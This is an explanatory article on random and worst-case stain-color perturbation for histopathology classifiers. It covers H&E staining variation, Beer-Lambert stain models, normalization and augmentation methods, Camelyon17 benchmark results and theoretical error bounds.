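# Random and Worst-Case Stain-Color Perturbation for Histopathology Classifiers

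## How staining produces color, and why it differs between laboratories

Histopathology is the study of disease in thin slices of tissue under a microscope. The slices are almost transparent, so laboratories dye them first, most often with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Hematoxylin colors cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin colors most other tissue pink. Scanners turn the dyed slices into digital images, which neural networks can then classify, for example by marking which regions contain tumor. But the same tissue comes out in somewhat different colors in different laboratories, and a classifier trained on one laboratory's images often makes more mistakes on another's. One response is stain-color perturbation, in which developers change the colors of the training images, either at random or in whatever way most damages the classifier's predictions, so that the classifier learns not to depend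 on an exact shade.

### From tissue to patch

*Decoding (digital) histopathology* (Dammak, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes how laboratories prepare slides, for readers from computing. Technicians first fix the tissue in a formaldehyde solution, which links its proteins together and stops decay. They remove the water with alcohol and xylene, let paraffin wax soak in, and embed the sample in a wax block. They then use a microtome to cut sections 2 to 5 micrometers thick, place the sections on glass, stain them in dye baths, and seal each one under a cover slip. A scanner produces a whole-slide image, which can measure more than 100,000 pixels on each side. This is far too large for most networks to process at once, so developers cut it into small square patches that the network classifies one at a time.

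Color can change at several of these steps, starting with the reagents. Laboratories use different dye manufacturers, recipes and staining protocols. *Virtual Evaluation of Hematoxylin & Eosin via Digital Pathology Survey (VEED) Project* (the VEED study) adds that ready-diluted dyes degrade with temperature and storage time, and that some variation is deliberate because pathologists prefer different balances of blue and pink.

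Staining time also affects color. In *Quantitative assessment of H&E staining for pathology*, Dunn, Brettle and colleagues (2024) stained small discs of absorbent film, fixed to glass slides, for between 15 seconds and 6 minutes. The light the film absorbed rose almost perfectly linearly with time. They also found that staining varies within one clinical laboratory, even between runs of the same protocol. They tested film in three of the laboratory's staining machines, all the same model. On each machine, absorbance varied by 6 to 9% within a single run and by 23 to 30% over five working days (standard deviation as a share of the mean).

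A thicker section holds more dye and looks darker. According to *Color standardization and optimization in whole slide imaging*, laboratories in Japan typically aim for a thickness of 3 to 4 micrometers and those in the United States for 4 to 5. The scanner then adds a color cast. In *Stain Normalization of Histopathological Images Based on Deep Learning*, for example, one set of slides looked pink overall when scanned with an Aperio scanner and more purple with a Hamamatsu.

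The color differences between laboratories are often small to the human eye. Dunn, Brettle and colleagues (2025) had 247 laboratories stain the same kind of tissue for *An international study of stain variability in histopathology*, and 60% of the slides differed from the average color by an amount visible only on close inspection. Classifiers are more sensitive to these differences. Tellez, Litjens and colleagues (2019) note in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* that networks trained on a single laboratory's images often underperform on images from other laboratories.

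### The Beer-Lambert model

Most methods for changing stain color rest on one physical law. As light passes through a dyed section, each thin layer absorbs a fixed fraction of the light that reaches it, so the intensity falls exponentially with the amount of dye. For a color image the Beer-Lambert model reads

I = I₀ exp(−Wh)

Here I holds the pixel's red, green and blue values, and I₀ is the value where no tissue blocks the light, usually 255. W is a matrix with three rows, one per color channel, and two columns, one per stain. Each column is a stain vector, which records how strongly that stain absorbs red, green and blue. The two numbers in h are the stain concentrations, the amounts of hematoxylin and eosin in the pixel. The exponential applies to each channel separately.

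Taking logarithms gives −ln(I/I₀) = Wh. The left side is the optical density, in which the contributions of the two stains add. Doubling a stain vector and halving its concentration leaves the image unchanged, so the usual convention fixes the scale by giving every stain vector a length of 1.

For example, a pixel might have a hematoxylin concentration of 0.6 and an eosin concentration of 0.3, with stain vectors of (0.65, 0.70, 0.29) for hematoxylin and (0.07, 0.99, 0.11) for eosin.

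| Channel | From hematoxylin | From eosin | Optical density | Share of light transmitted | Pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.390 | 0.021 | 0.411 | 0.663 | 169 |
| Green | 0.420 | 0.297 | 0.717 | 0.488 | 124 |
| Blue | 0.174 | 0.033 | 0.207 | 0.813 | 207 |

The pixel is a light purple, (169, 124, 207). Raising the hematoxylin concentration by 20%, from 0.6 to 0.72, changes it to (156, 114, 200). Hematoxylin absorbs green slightly more strongly than red, but green falls by only 10 while red falls by 13, because the pixel was already transmitting less green light. If a laboratory cuts sections at 5 micrometers instead of 4 and dye uptake rises in proportion, both stain concentrations increase by a quarter and the original pixel becomes (153, 104, 197).

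Given the stain vectors, software can also reverse the calculation and recover the concentrations from the pixel's optical density. Ruifrok and Johnston (2001) introduced this procedure, called color deconvolution, in *Quantification of histochemical staining by color deconvolution*.

Working backward from a pixel's color to its stain concentrations doesn't always give an exact answer, because a pixel supplies three measurements and the model has only two unknowns. With the vectors above, a red value of 169 and a green value of 124 imply concentrations of 0.6 and 0.3, which require a blue value of 207. If a different scanner records the same spot with the same red and green but a blue value of 190, no amounts of these two stains will produce that color. Software can change the stain vectors to fit it, or add a third, residual vector for the color the two stains don't explain, as Schoenpflug,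 van den Berg and colleagues (2026) do in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*. They also caution that blood, dead tissue and heavily pigmented areas behave differently from ordinary tissue when staining varies, and would need a more elaborate model.

### Random and worst-case changes

If a developer lets the hematoxylin concentration in a training patch rise or fall by up to 20%, the possible images form a perturbation family, and the 20% limit is its budget. Developers can use such a family in training in two quite different ways.

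In random perturbation, or stain augmentation, the developer draws a fresh factor between 0.8 and 1.2 each time a patch comes up, recolors the patch and keeps its label. Training then lowers the average loss over the family, where the loss is a number measuring how wrong the classifier's prediction is. In worst-case perturbation, an algorithm searches the same interval for the factor that gives the highest loss on that patch, and training lowers that maximum. Writing T_δ(x) for patch x recolored with parameters δ, f for the classifier and y for the correct label, the two quantities are

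random: average over δ of loss(f(T_δ(x)), y)

worst case: maximum over δ within the budget of loss(f(T_δ(x)), y)

The worst case therefore depends on the classifier as well as the image, and it moves as training proceeds.

The choice between random and worst-case perturbation hardly matters with one parameter, because random draws soon cover the whole interval, but it matters more as parameters are added. Two stain concentrations and the six entries of W make eight parameters. If the damaging combination requires all eight to be in the top tenth of their ranges, independent uniform draws will hit it about once in a hundred million tries, while a search guided by the classifier's loss may find it in a few steps. However, real laboratories may never produce those colors, in which case worst-case training wastes effort on them.

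### Camelyon17 and the WILDS split

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Measuring one in histopathology requires labeled slides from several hospitals, and the standard source is Camelyon17. *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018) describes the dataset, which has 1,000 slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, 200 from each of five Dutch medical centers. The task is to find metastases, deposits of cancer that have spread from the breast. Observers outlined every metastasis on 50 slides, ten per center.

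Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) turned those 50 slides into a patch-classification test in *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift. Each patch is 96 by 96 pixels, a little under a tenth of a millimeter across. It counts as tumor if its central 32-by-32-pixel square contains at least one tumor pixel. Half of the patches in each part of the data are tumor, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The training data come from three hospitals, the validation data (used to choose settings and decide when to stop training) from a fourth, and the final test data from a fifth. Koh and colleagues picked the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive.

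The last column below gives the average accuracy of ten networks that they trained from scratch without stain augmentation.

| Part of the data | Hospitals | Slides | Patches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1–3 | 30 | 302,436 | – |
| Validation, same hospitals | 1–3 | the same 30 | 33,560 | 93.2% |
| Validation, held-out hospital | 4 | 10 | 34,904 | 84.9% |
| Test, held-out hospital | 5 | 10 | 85,054 | 70.3% |

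The drop from 93.2% to 70.3% probably exaggerates the effect of changing hospitals, because the 93.2% was measured on patches from the same slides used for training, and neighboring patches overlap. In a second experiment, Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. This gain of about 12 points is a more cautious estimate, and it shows that a good part of the difficulty comes from the shift between hospitals rather than from unusually hard tissue.

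The results are also noisy. The ten networks differed only in their random starting point, yet their test accuracies had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. A lead of three or four points in a single run on this test is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Many other studies report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, some failures can leave it unchanged. For example, if a darker stain raised every patch's tumor score by the same amount, AUC would stay the same, but a classifier with a fixed cutoff would start to label healthy tissue as cancerous.

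### Shifts that no stain model can produce

Koh and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Tellez and colleagues, name staining as the main source of variation between the Camelyon17 hospitals. This is the best reason to expect stain perturbation to help. But images from a new hospital also differ in other ways, many of which cannot be reproduced by any family of perturbations built from two stains.

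The Beer-Lambert model cannot reproduce blur, because it recolors each pixel from that pixel's own stain content, whereas blur mixes a pixel with its neighbors. No choice of W and h, applied across a whole patch, will soften the edge of a nucleus. The model also cannot reproduce the changes in fine texture caused by sensor noise and JPEG compression, the damage to cell shape caused by poor fixation, folds in the section, or air bubbles under the cover slip. Schoenpflug and colleagues state that their stain simulation leaves out folds, bubbles, blur and scanner effects on sharpness.

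A single physical cause can have some effects that the model reproduces and others that it cannot. A thicker section is darker, which the model reproduces well, but its nuclei also overlap and lose detail, which the model cannot reproduce. Scanner differences can also have both kinds of effect. In Camelyon17, three of the five centers had their slides scanned on one machine at Radboud University Medical Center, while Utrecht and the laboratory LabPON each used a scanner from a different manufacturer. LabPON's files also needed a separate, proprietary converter. Some pairs of centers therefore differ in staining but share a scanner, while others differ in both.

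Hospitals also treat patients of different ages and backgrounds, with different cancers at different stages. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) point out in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that most patients from two of the three WILDS training hospitals had stage pN1 disease, while nearly half of those from the third had the more advanced pN2. This stage mix partly reflects how the Camelyon17 organizers built the dataset, because they assembled "artificial patients" from each center's slides and chose the slides to include metastases of every size. The tumors still differ in size between centers, and recoloring a patch does not change that. Among the 100 slides per center that the organizers released with labels, micrometastases (deposits of roughly 0.2 to 2 millimeters) were the largest finding on 22 slides from Rijnstate Hospital and on only 4 from LabPON.

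The central question is whether robustness to a chosen family of color changes carries over to the shifts that occur between hospitals. It might, if color differences cause most of the lost accuracy, or if a classifier that can no longer rely on color uses tissue structure that remains informative at every site. The classifier could just as well use sharpness or compression texture, which also vary between sites. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to one kind of shift need not transfer to another, and cite models that withstand artificial image corruptions but fail on new datasets.

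Accuracy at a held-out hospital is not enough to isolate the effect of staining, because other things differ there too. Changing one thing at a time helps to separate the causes. For example, Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2025), in *Staining normalization in histopathology*, sent sections from the same tissue blocks to 66 laboratories in 11 countries and held everything except the staining constant.

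## Stain normalization and random stain augmentation, step by step

Developers can respond to color differences between laboratories in two opposite ways. Stain normalization recolors every image toward one reference appearance, usually that of a single template image, so that the classifier receives similar colors wherever a slide comes from. Stain augmentation instead widens the range of colors in the training images. According to Tellez and colleagues, a normalizer must bring both the training and test images to the template's colors, while an augmentation must produce a range of colors that contains those of both the training and test laboratories. A developer can't check whether that range covers a laboratory that hasn't yet sent slides.

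### Reinhard: matching averages and spreads

Reinhard normalization, the simplest of the common normalizers, takes no account of stains. It began as a way to give one photograph the colors of another. The software first converts the image from red, green and blue to a color space such as LAB, which has one channel for lightness and two for color (green to red, and blue to yellow). Red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together, so adjusting one alone produces odd colors. The LAB channels are more independent, so the software can adjust them separately.

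For each channel it computes the mean and the standard deviation over the image, a_i and d_i, and over the template, a_t and d_t. Every pixel's lightness l then becomes

l′ = (d_t / d_i)(l − a_i) + a_t

On the lightness scale, 0 is black and 100 is white. If a patch has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the template has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 15, a pixel with lightness 50 moves to (15/10) × (50 − 60) + 70 = 55. The software applies the same rule to the other two channels, then converts the result back to red, green and blue.

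This works well when the patch and the template contain similar tissue, but can fail otherwise, because a patch's average color depends on its contents as well as on how the laboratory stained it. For example, suppose a patch of mostly bare glass has a mean lightness of 90 and a standard deviation of 5, while a template full of dense tumor has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 15. A near-white glass pixel with lightness 93 becomes 3 × (93 − 90) + 55 = 64, so the empty background takes on the tone of tissue.

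### Macenko and Vahadane: estimating each slide's stains

The stains' contributions add in optical density, so software can separate each dye's color from its amount and replace only the color. This requires the stain vectors of that particular slide. Before 2009, users mostly relied on fixed published vectors or manually selected an area that contained only one stain. Macenko, Niethammer and colleagues automated this step in *A Method for Normalizing Histology Slides for Quantitative Analysis*. Developers now use their procedure for normalization as follows.

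1. Convert every pixel to optical density, and drop those below 0.15, which hold almost no stain. (Macenko and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, so a channel at this limit lets through 71% of the light.)
2. Find the plane that best fits the remaining pixels with singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the few directions that account for most of a set of data.
3. Project the pixels onto this plane, scale each one to length 1 so that only its direction remains, and measure its angle within the plane.
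4. Take the 1st and 99th percentiles of the angles. These two directions are the stain vectors.
5. Compute the stain concentrations. For each stain, take the 99th percentile as a robust maximum, and rescale the concentrations so that this maximum equals the template's.
6. Rebuild the image from the rescaled concentrations and the template's stain vectors.

The fourth step uses the extreme angles because no pixel can contain a negative amount of dye, so every mixture must lie between the two pure stains. With the stain vectors from the earlier example, hematoxylin and eosin are about 39 degrees apart, and the light purple pixel (169, 124, 207) lies between them, 13 degrees from hematoxylin and 26 from eosin. The most common angle in an image belongs to a common mixture, so searching for peaks would find the wrong colors. Macenko and colleagues use percentiles instead of the true minimum and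 maximum so that a few noisy pixels can't determine the result.

They ran the procedure on twelve slides that varied considerably. The estimated vectors formed a tight cluster for each stain, but they differed from slide to slide and from the standard values. In an example image, the part of the color outside the plane was close to zero, as expected if two stains explain the image. With three or more stains, the results were sometimes inconsistent.

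Vahadane normalization estimates the same quantities by a different route, which Ramakrishnan, Anand and Sethi (2019), in *Fast GPU-Enabled Color Normalization for Digital Pathology*, set out in formulas. Let V be the matrix of optical densities, with one column per pixel. The method looks for stain vectors W and concentrations H that minimize

‖V − WH‖² + λ × (sum of all entries of H)

No entry of W or H may be negative, and each stain vector must have length 1. The first term measures how badly the two stains reproduce the image. It doesn't determine a unique pair of stain vectors by itself, because any two vectors in the right plane that enclose all the pixel directions reproduce the pixels exactly. The second term penalizes the total amount of dye. The further apart the two vectors are, the more dye it takes to produce the same pixel, so the penalty favors the pair that fits most tightly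 around the data. It also pushes small concentrations to zero, which fits the assumption that most structures take up mainly one stain. The usual weight λ is 0.1. This method is called sparse non-negative matrix factorization.

The recoloring then resembles Macenko's. For each stain, the software multiplies the image's concentrations by the ratio of the template's 99th-percentile concentration to the image's own, then combines the scaled concentrations with the template's stain vectors. A pixel that had twice as much of a stain as its neighbor still does, which preserves the tissue pattern.

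Factorization has no direct solution, so the computer approaches the answer by repeated adjustment. Macenko and colleagues had rejected earlier methods of this type because, with only three color channels, they tended to converge inconsistently. In one case, the researchers had to manipulate the data to avoid getting two purple stains.

TIAToolbox, a software library for pathology images, includes the Reinhard, Macenko and Vahadane normalizers and one based on Ruifrok and Johnston's fixed stain vectors, according to its guide *Stain Normalization*.

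### Errors from the template, pale tissue and blood

Each of these methods copies some statistics from the template, so an unusual template affects every image. According to Khan and colleagues, a specialist usually chooses the template by judgment, and some developers assemble a composite template from patches that show different tissue structures. This variety helps because a template with few dark nuclei can have a low 99th-percentile hematoxylin concentration. If that value is 0.5 in the template and 1.5 in the slide to be normalized, the Macenko and Vahadane methods will cut every hematoxylin concentration in the slide to a third, and its nuclei will look washed out even if the laboratory stained them well.

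The tissue in the slide can cause errors too. A patch that contains only crowded nuclei may have no pixel of pure eosin. If its pinkest pixels are the light purple (169, 124, 207) from before, which is a mixture of both dyes, Macenko's fourth step still takes their extreme angle as pure eosin, although it is only 13 degrees from hematoxylin when it should be 39. If the template's vectors are those of the worked example, step 6 then repaints these pixels a vivid pink, (240, 110, 232), before any rescaling of concentrations.

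Ramakrishnan and colleagues found several faults in the original Vahadane software. It assumes that bare glass has the value 255 in every channel, so the normalized image can have false colors when the background is slightly dark or tinted. When a patch is mostly pale background, or has only a few very dark nuclei, the concentrations vary too little to determine the stain vectors. The software also sometimes swaps the two stains, which gives the nuclei eosin's color. If a developer normalizes a large slide patch by patch, each patch gets its own estimate, so colors can change abruptly from one patch to the next.

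They make three simple repairs. First, they estimate the glass color for each channel from the slide's brightest pixels. Second, they estimate the stain vectors once per slide, from up to 20 patches that contain tissue. Third, they tell the stains apart by comparing the difference between red and blue, whereas the original software compared only blue.

Blood is harder to deal with. *Robust blind color deconvolution and blood detection on histological images* (Pérez-Bueno, Engan and Molina, 2024) explains that blood reacts differently to the dyes and usually turns red, a color that no mixture of hematoxylin and eosin gives. A method with two stain vectors has to shift them to fit the blood. Macenko's procedure discards only 1% of the pixels at each end, so blood that covers more than 1% of a patch can pull a stain vector toward its own color. Vahadane's software takes the median estimate over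 several patches, which protects it from small areas of blood but not from a large hemorrhage.

Pérez-Bueno and colleagues note that using a third stain vector as a remedy makes the estimates of hematoxylin and eosin worse in tissue that doesn't need one, so they work in two stages. The software first fits three colors and marks the pixels that hematoxylin and eosin explain poorly. It then removes those pixels and fits two stains to the rest.

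### HED jitter

HED jitter is the standard form of random stain augmentation. It uses the same stain matrix for every image, so it doesn't need to estimate each image's stains. HED stands for hematoxylin, eosin and DAB, a brown dye used in other kinds of staining. An H&E slide contains no DAB, so the third channel acts as a residual.

Gao and colleagues give the procedure as an algorithm. Let x be a pixel's red, green and blue values, scaled to the range 0 to 1, and let M be the fixed matrix whose three rows are the stain vectors.

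1. Compute the stain concentrations, S = −log(x)M⁻¹. (In practice the software adds a tiny number to x, because the logarithm of zero does not exist.)
2. Draw a scaling factor a uniformly from [1 − s, 1 + s] and a shift b uniformly from [−s, s].
3. Compute the new concentrations, S′ = aS + b.
4. Convert back with x′ = exp(−S′M), and cut off any value outside the valid range.

Tellez and colleagues draw separate random values for each channel and use the same values for every pixel in a patch. The budget is a single number, s. They set s to 0.05 for light augmentation and 0.2 for strong augmentation, choosing both values by looking at the resulting images.

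The table below shows how these settings can change the light purple pixel. It uses natural logarithms and Ruifrok and Johnston's stain vectors, with all three channels set to the same end of their ranges.

| Setting | Hematoxylin | Eosin | Residual | Pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 | (169, 124, 207) |
| s = 0.05, lowest | 0.52 | 0.235 | −0.05 | (181, 144, 222) |
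| s = 0.05, highest | 0.68 | 0.365 | 0.05 | (158, 107, 193) |
| s = 0.2, lowest | 0.28 | 0.04 | −0.20 | (224, 226, 255) |
| s = 0.2, highest | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.20 | (128, 69, 157) |

The light setting makes the pixel a paler or deeper purple, as an ordinary change of laboratory might. The strong setting can turn it almost white or dark violet. In the almost-white version, the residual concentration is negative, which no dye can produce, and the blue value would be 274 if the software didn't cap it at 255.

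Concentrations can change by a larger fraction than s, because the shift adds to the scaling. At s = 0.2, hematoxylin in this pixel can change by 53% in either direction and eosin by 87%. The shift matters more in pixels that contain less stain. White glass contains none, so scaling doesn't change it, but the highest shifts at s = 0.2 turn it into (209, 162, 201), a dusky pink. The same value of b shifts the image 2.3 times as far in software that uses base-10 instead of natural logarithms, so two studies that both report s = 0.05 may have used different perturbation budgets.

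HED jitter can't reproduce some real differences between laboratories, however large the budget. If M describes the slide's dyes correctly, scaling changes only how much of each dye there appears to be, so it can't turn a bluish hematoxylin into a redder one. The residual channel and the shifts can change the hue, but the shifts tint the whole patch equally, including the glass. Li, Hu and colleagues object in *A Laplacian Pyramid Based Generative H&E Stain Augmentation Network* that this kind of jitter is also prone to producing stains that look unreal. Both criticisms can hold, since the jitter can include colors that no laboratory produces while missing some that laboratories do produce.

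### Drawing colors from real slides

A developer can reduce both problems by taking the variation from actual images. *RandStainNA* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2022) does this by turning Reinhard normalization into an augmentation. It describes an image's stain style with six numbers, the mean and standard deviation of each LAB channel. Before training, the software computes these numbers for the training images and fits a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, to each of the six. During training, it draws six new numbers for every image and uses Reinhard's formula to normalize the image to this "virtual template", so the same image has different colors each time. The full version also picks a color space at random for each step, from LAB, HED and HSV (hue, saturation and value).

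The perturbation range here comes from the training data, so no one has to tune it by eye. But if the training images come from one laboratory with consistent staining, the distributions will be narrow and the augmentation will produce little variation. Shen and colleagues found that statistics from a small random sample of patches work nearly as well as those from the whole training set. This helps when a developer can't collect all the images in one place, as in federated learning, where each hospital keeps its own data.

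RandStainNA can still produce unlikely colors. A Gaussian has no limits, and with six independent draws, about a quarter of the virtual templates will have at least one number more than two standard deviations from its average. Independent draws can also combine the lightness of one laboratory's slides with the hue of another's. The six numbers reflect tissue as well as stain, as in ordinary Reinhard normalization, so if the training set includes both fat and dense tumor, some tumor patches will receive the pale average color of fat.

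Stain mix-up varies the dye colors themselves. The software uses Vahadane's factorization to estimate the stain vectors W_i of a labeled training image and W_j of an image from another laboratory. It then mixes them,

W* = αW_i + (1 − α)W_j, with α drawn uniformly from [0, 1]

and rebuilds the training image from W* and its own concentrations, after scaling these by a random factor. For H&E images the developers of the method drew that factor from 0.8 to 1.2.

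Suppose the second laboratory's eosin vector is the same as in the worked example, but its hematoxylin vector is (0.55, 0.76, 0.35), which absorbs less red light than the example's (0.65, 0.70, 0.29). With stain vectors halfway between the two laboratories', the light purple pixel changes from (169, 124, 207) to (174, 122, 204). With the second laboratory's vectors, it becomes (180, 120, 200). The amounts of dye stay the same and only the hematoxylin's color changes, a kind of change that HED jitter handles poorly.

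The mixed vectors lie between two sets of estimated vectors, so the colors should be plausible if the estimates are right. Errors in the estimates carry over to the mixed vectors. For example, if the factorization swaps the stains in one of the two images and α is 0.5, both columns of W* become the same average of hematoxylin and eosin. Nuclei and their surroundings then have the same hue and differ only in darkness.

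### HistAuGAN: recoloring with a trained network

All the methods so far recolor an image with a short formula. *Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (Wagner, Khalili and colleagues, 2021) introduced HistAuGAN, which learns the recoloring from examples. HistAuGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Developers had already used GANs for stain normalization, but those GANs can change the tissue in an image along with its color. For instance, if one laboratory's images contain more tumor, the generator can make its imitations of them more convincing by adding structures that look like tumor.

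HistAuGAN is designed to prevent this by storing structure and color separately. A content encoder reduces the image to a description of its tissue, such as the size and position of the nuclei. An attribute encoder reduces it to eight numbers that describe its color. A third input, the domain vector, specifies which hospital's style to use. The generator builds an image from all three. One part of the training loss penalizes differences between an original image and the result of converting it to another hospital's style and back. Another part keeps the eight color numbers close to a standard normal distribution, so that random draws from it give usable colors.

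To augment a patch, the software keeps its content description, picks a hospital, draws eight new color numbers and runs the generator. It can also blend two hospitals by setting the domain vector partway between them. Wagner and colleagues applied this augmentation to half of the images during classifier training.

In principle, a network like this can imitate any difference between hospitals, including the blur and compression that stain models don't capture. Wagner and colleagues suggest that HistAuGAN does so, based on evidence that recolored images from different hospitals mix well when grouped by color statistics. But those statistics were averages of each color channel over a whole tile, which hardly change when an image is blurred. The test therefore shows that the colors overlap, but not whether HistAuGAN imitates blur.

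The extra flexibility brings a risk that the generator will change the tissue's structure as well as its color. Wagner and colleagues asked a pathologist to compare 40 recolored tiles with their originals. The pathologist rated 24 as highly similar, found structural changes in another 11 that would not affect a diagnosis, and judged the other 5 unfit for diagnostic use. With so few tiles, the true share of unfit images could be anywhere from about 4% to 27%. A recolored patch keeps its original label, so if the generator erases the tumor cells from a tumor patch, the classifier trains on a wrong label.

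Li and colleagues address this with a network called G-SAN, which splits an image into a small, blurry version and several layers of fine detail. G-SAN does most of the recoloring in the blurry version, which contains most of the stain difference, and adjusts the detail layers only lightly. It also doesn't require a record of each image's laboratory, because it treats all H&E colors as one continuous range.

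### How the methods compare

| Method | What it can vary | Data it needs | Runs on new slides? | How it yields implausible images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinhard | Channel means and spreads, toward one template | A template | Yes | Tints glass when the template holds denser tissue |
| Macenko | Stain vectors and amounts, toward one template | A template | Yes | Treats a mixture or blood as a pure stain |
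| Vahadane | Stain vectors and amounts, toward one template | A template | Yes | Swaps the stains or tints the background |
| HED jitter | Amounts of three fixed colors, plus an overall tint | Only the training images | No | Draws extreme or negative amounts |
| RandStainNA | Channel means and spreads, at random | Training images with varied colors | No | Gives one tissue the average color of another |
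| Stain mix-up | Stain vectors between two laboratories, plus overall strength | Unlabeled images from other laboratories | No | Repeats errors in the estimated stain vectors |
| HistAuGAN | In principle, anything that differs between the training hospitals | Images from several hospitals, marked by hospital | No | Alters the tissue |

A hospital that relies on normalization has to process every new slide before classifying it, whereas augmentation is used only during training. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' software takes a few minutes to normalize an image of 5 billion pixels. More seriously, if the software normalizes a bloody slide incorrectly, the error directly affects that patient's result, whereas a bad augmented image spoils only one training example among many thousands. Li and colleagues add that a classifier trained only on normalized images has had little exposure to color variation,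 so it may perform badly when the normalizer fails to remove some.

Normalization and augmentation overlap, as RandStainNA shows. SPIE's *Color-adjusting technique for histopathology image datasets of stained tissue* describes Stain SAN, which adjusts an image's stain colors to fit a target distribution and then randomly perturbs the stain amounts. Its lead researcher, Taebin Kim, regards normalization, augmentation and stain mix-up as special cases of Stain SAN. A target with a single color gives normalization, and a wider target gives augmentation.

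The data requirements affect how to interpret tests on a held-out center. Stain mix-up, as its developers used it, takes stain vectors from unlabeled images from the test center. Wagner and colleagues likewise trained the HistAuGAN model they released on all five Camelyon17 centers. A classifier trained with either method has been indirectly exposed to the test hospital's colors, even if it was trained without that hospital's labels. This is reasonable when a hospital can supply some slides in advance, but it is an easier task than using HED jitter, where the developer has to guess the new hospital's colors without seeing any of them.

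## What theory says about randomizing stain color

Tellez and colleagues express what stain augmentation must achieve as a formula. Let φ_train and φ_test be the ranges of color in the training and test images, and φ_augment the range that the augmentation produces. The coverage condition is

φ_augment ⊇ φ_train and φ_augment ⊇ φ_test

so the augmented images must include every color found in either set. Developers usually try to meet it by making the augmentation strong.

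More training data won't show whether the second half of the condition holds for a new hospital. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a theorem in which the same training data are compatible with two target distributions that occupy different regions, so no amount of labeled training data can determine which one the learner will face. Hong (2026), in *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees*, calibrates the range on images from the training hospitals, which helps only if new hospitals resemble them.

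Meeting the condition wouldn't be enough either, because it doesn't account for how often each color is drawn. Suppose a new hospital's color requires all six of HED jitter's random numbers (two for each channel) to fall in the top tenth of their ranges. The augmentation can produce this color, but only one draw in a million will. With the 302,436 training patches of the WILDS split, such a color would appear about once every three passes through the data.

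*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) treats these two problems separately. One term in its error bound measures how much of the target data lies outside the range of the training data. This term is zero if the ranges coincide, but the bound still depends on the ratio of training data to target data in each region. Adaptation should be possible if that ratio stays well above zero everywhere.

The condition also depends only on color, not on the labels. An augmentation that made every tumor patch dark and every healthy patch pale could satisfy it and still teach the classifier to diagnose by darkness.

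### Four kinds of feature

Gao and colleagues explain more precisely when randomizing color should help. They sort image features by whether each one predicts the label across all hospitals and whether it varies between hospitals.

| Feature | Predicts the label? | Varies between hospitals? | Example in Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Yes | No | Cell features common to tumors everywhere |
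| Noise | No | No | Orientation of the patch |
| Robust domain-dependent | Yes | Yes | Tumor features linked to cancer stage |
| Spurious domain-dependent | No | Yes | Stain color |

Here, each hospital is a domain. Targeted augmentations randomize only the spurious domain-dependent features, while domain-invariant augmentations randomize everything that varies between hospitals, including the robust features. Generic augmentations, such as flipping the image, randomize the noise features.

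To compare these strategies, Gao and colleagues analyze a linear regression. Each hospital d has a list of robust attributes μ_robust and a list of spurious attributes μ_spu, all drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance τ². An image from that hospital shows each attribute with some added noise of variance σ². The label is a number,

y = β_obj · x_obj + β_robust · μ_robust + noise

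so the spurious attributes have no effect on it. The variance ratio γ² = τ²/σ² measures how much hospitals differ from one another compared with how much images differ within a hospital.

A model trained on a few hospitals will use the spurious features because they help identify the hospital. Each image contains only a noisy version of μ_robust, but the model can learn which μ_robust goes with each hospital. This works on the training hospitals but fails on a new one, where the same stain color may accompany quite different tumors. Collecting more images from the same hospitals doesn't help, because they add no new pairings of spurious and robust attributes.

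### Three bounds on the error at new hospitals

The theorems concern excess risk, the amount by which a model's expected squared error at new hospitals exceeds that of the best possible linear model. Let D be the number of training hospitals, p_robust the number of robust domain-dependent dimensions, and p_dom the number of all domain-dependent dimensions, robust and spurious together. All three results share the factor

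C = τ²γ²‖β_robust‖² / (1 + γ²)

which is what the robust features are worth, in the sense that a model that ignores them has an excess risk of exactly C.

Without augmentation, if D is smaller than p_dom,

excess risk ≥ C(1 − D/p_dom)

The attributes of D hospitals span at most D of the p_dom dimensions. The model has no data to learn from in the remaining directions, which contain on average a share 1 − D/p_dom of the true weights. The same bound applies to generic augmentation, such as flipping images, because it doesn't add hospitals.

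With targeted augmentation, for any r between 0 and 1,

excess risk ≤ C[1/D + 2(p_robust + 2) log(4Dp_robust) / (D(1 + γ²r)²)]

provided that D exceeds 2(p_robust + 2) log(4Dp_robust)/(1 − r)². The total number of spurious dimensions has dropped out, because the model no longer gains anything by using them. The bound shrinks at the rate log D/D, much as ordinary regression error shrinks with the number of examples, except that here hospitals take the place of examples.

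Domain-invariant augmentation gives an excess risk of exactly C for any number of training hospitals D, because it removes the robust features along with the spurious ones.

Gao and colleagues' simulation uses γ² = 10, with 5 robust and 500 spurious dimensions. With these values and 250 training hospitals, the formulas give an excess risk of at least 50% of C without augmentation and at most 3.3% of C with targeted augmentation. But 250 is a lot of hospitals. The upper bound applies only with about 108 or more, and at that number it is no lower than C. The theorem that directly compares the two strategies covers only 240 to 311 hospitals.

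In a simulation, Gao and colleagues trained ridge regressions (linear regressions with a penalty on large weights) and tested them on 1,000 new domains. With 100,000 training examples, targeted augmentation cut the error substantially even when the number of domains was well beyond the range that the theorem covers. Generic augmentation did no better than no augmentation.

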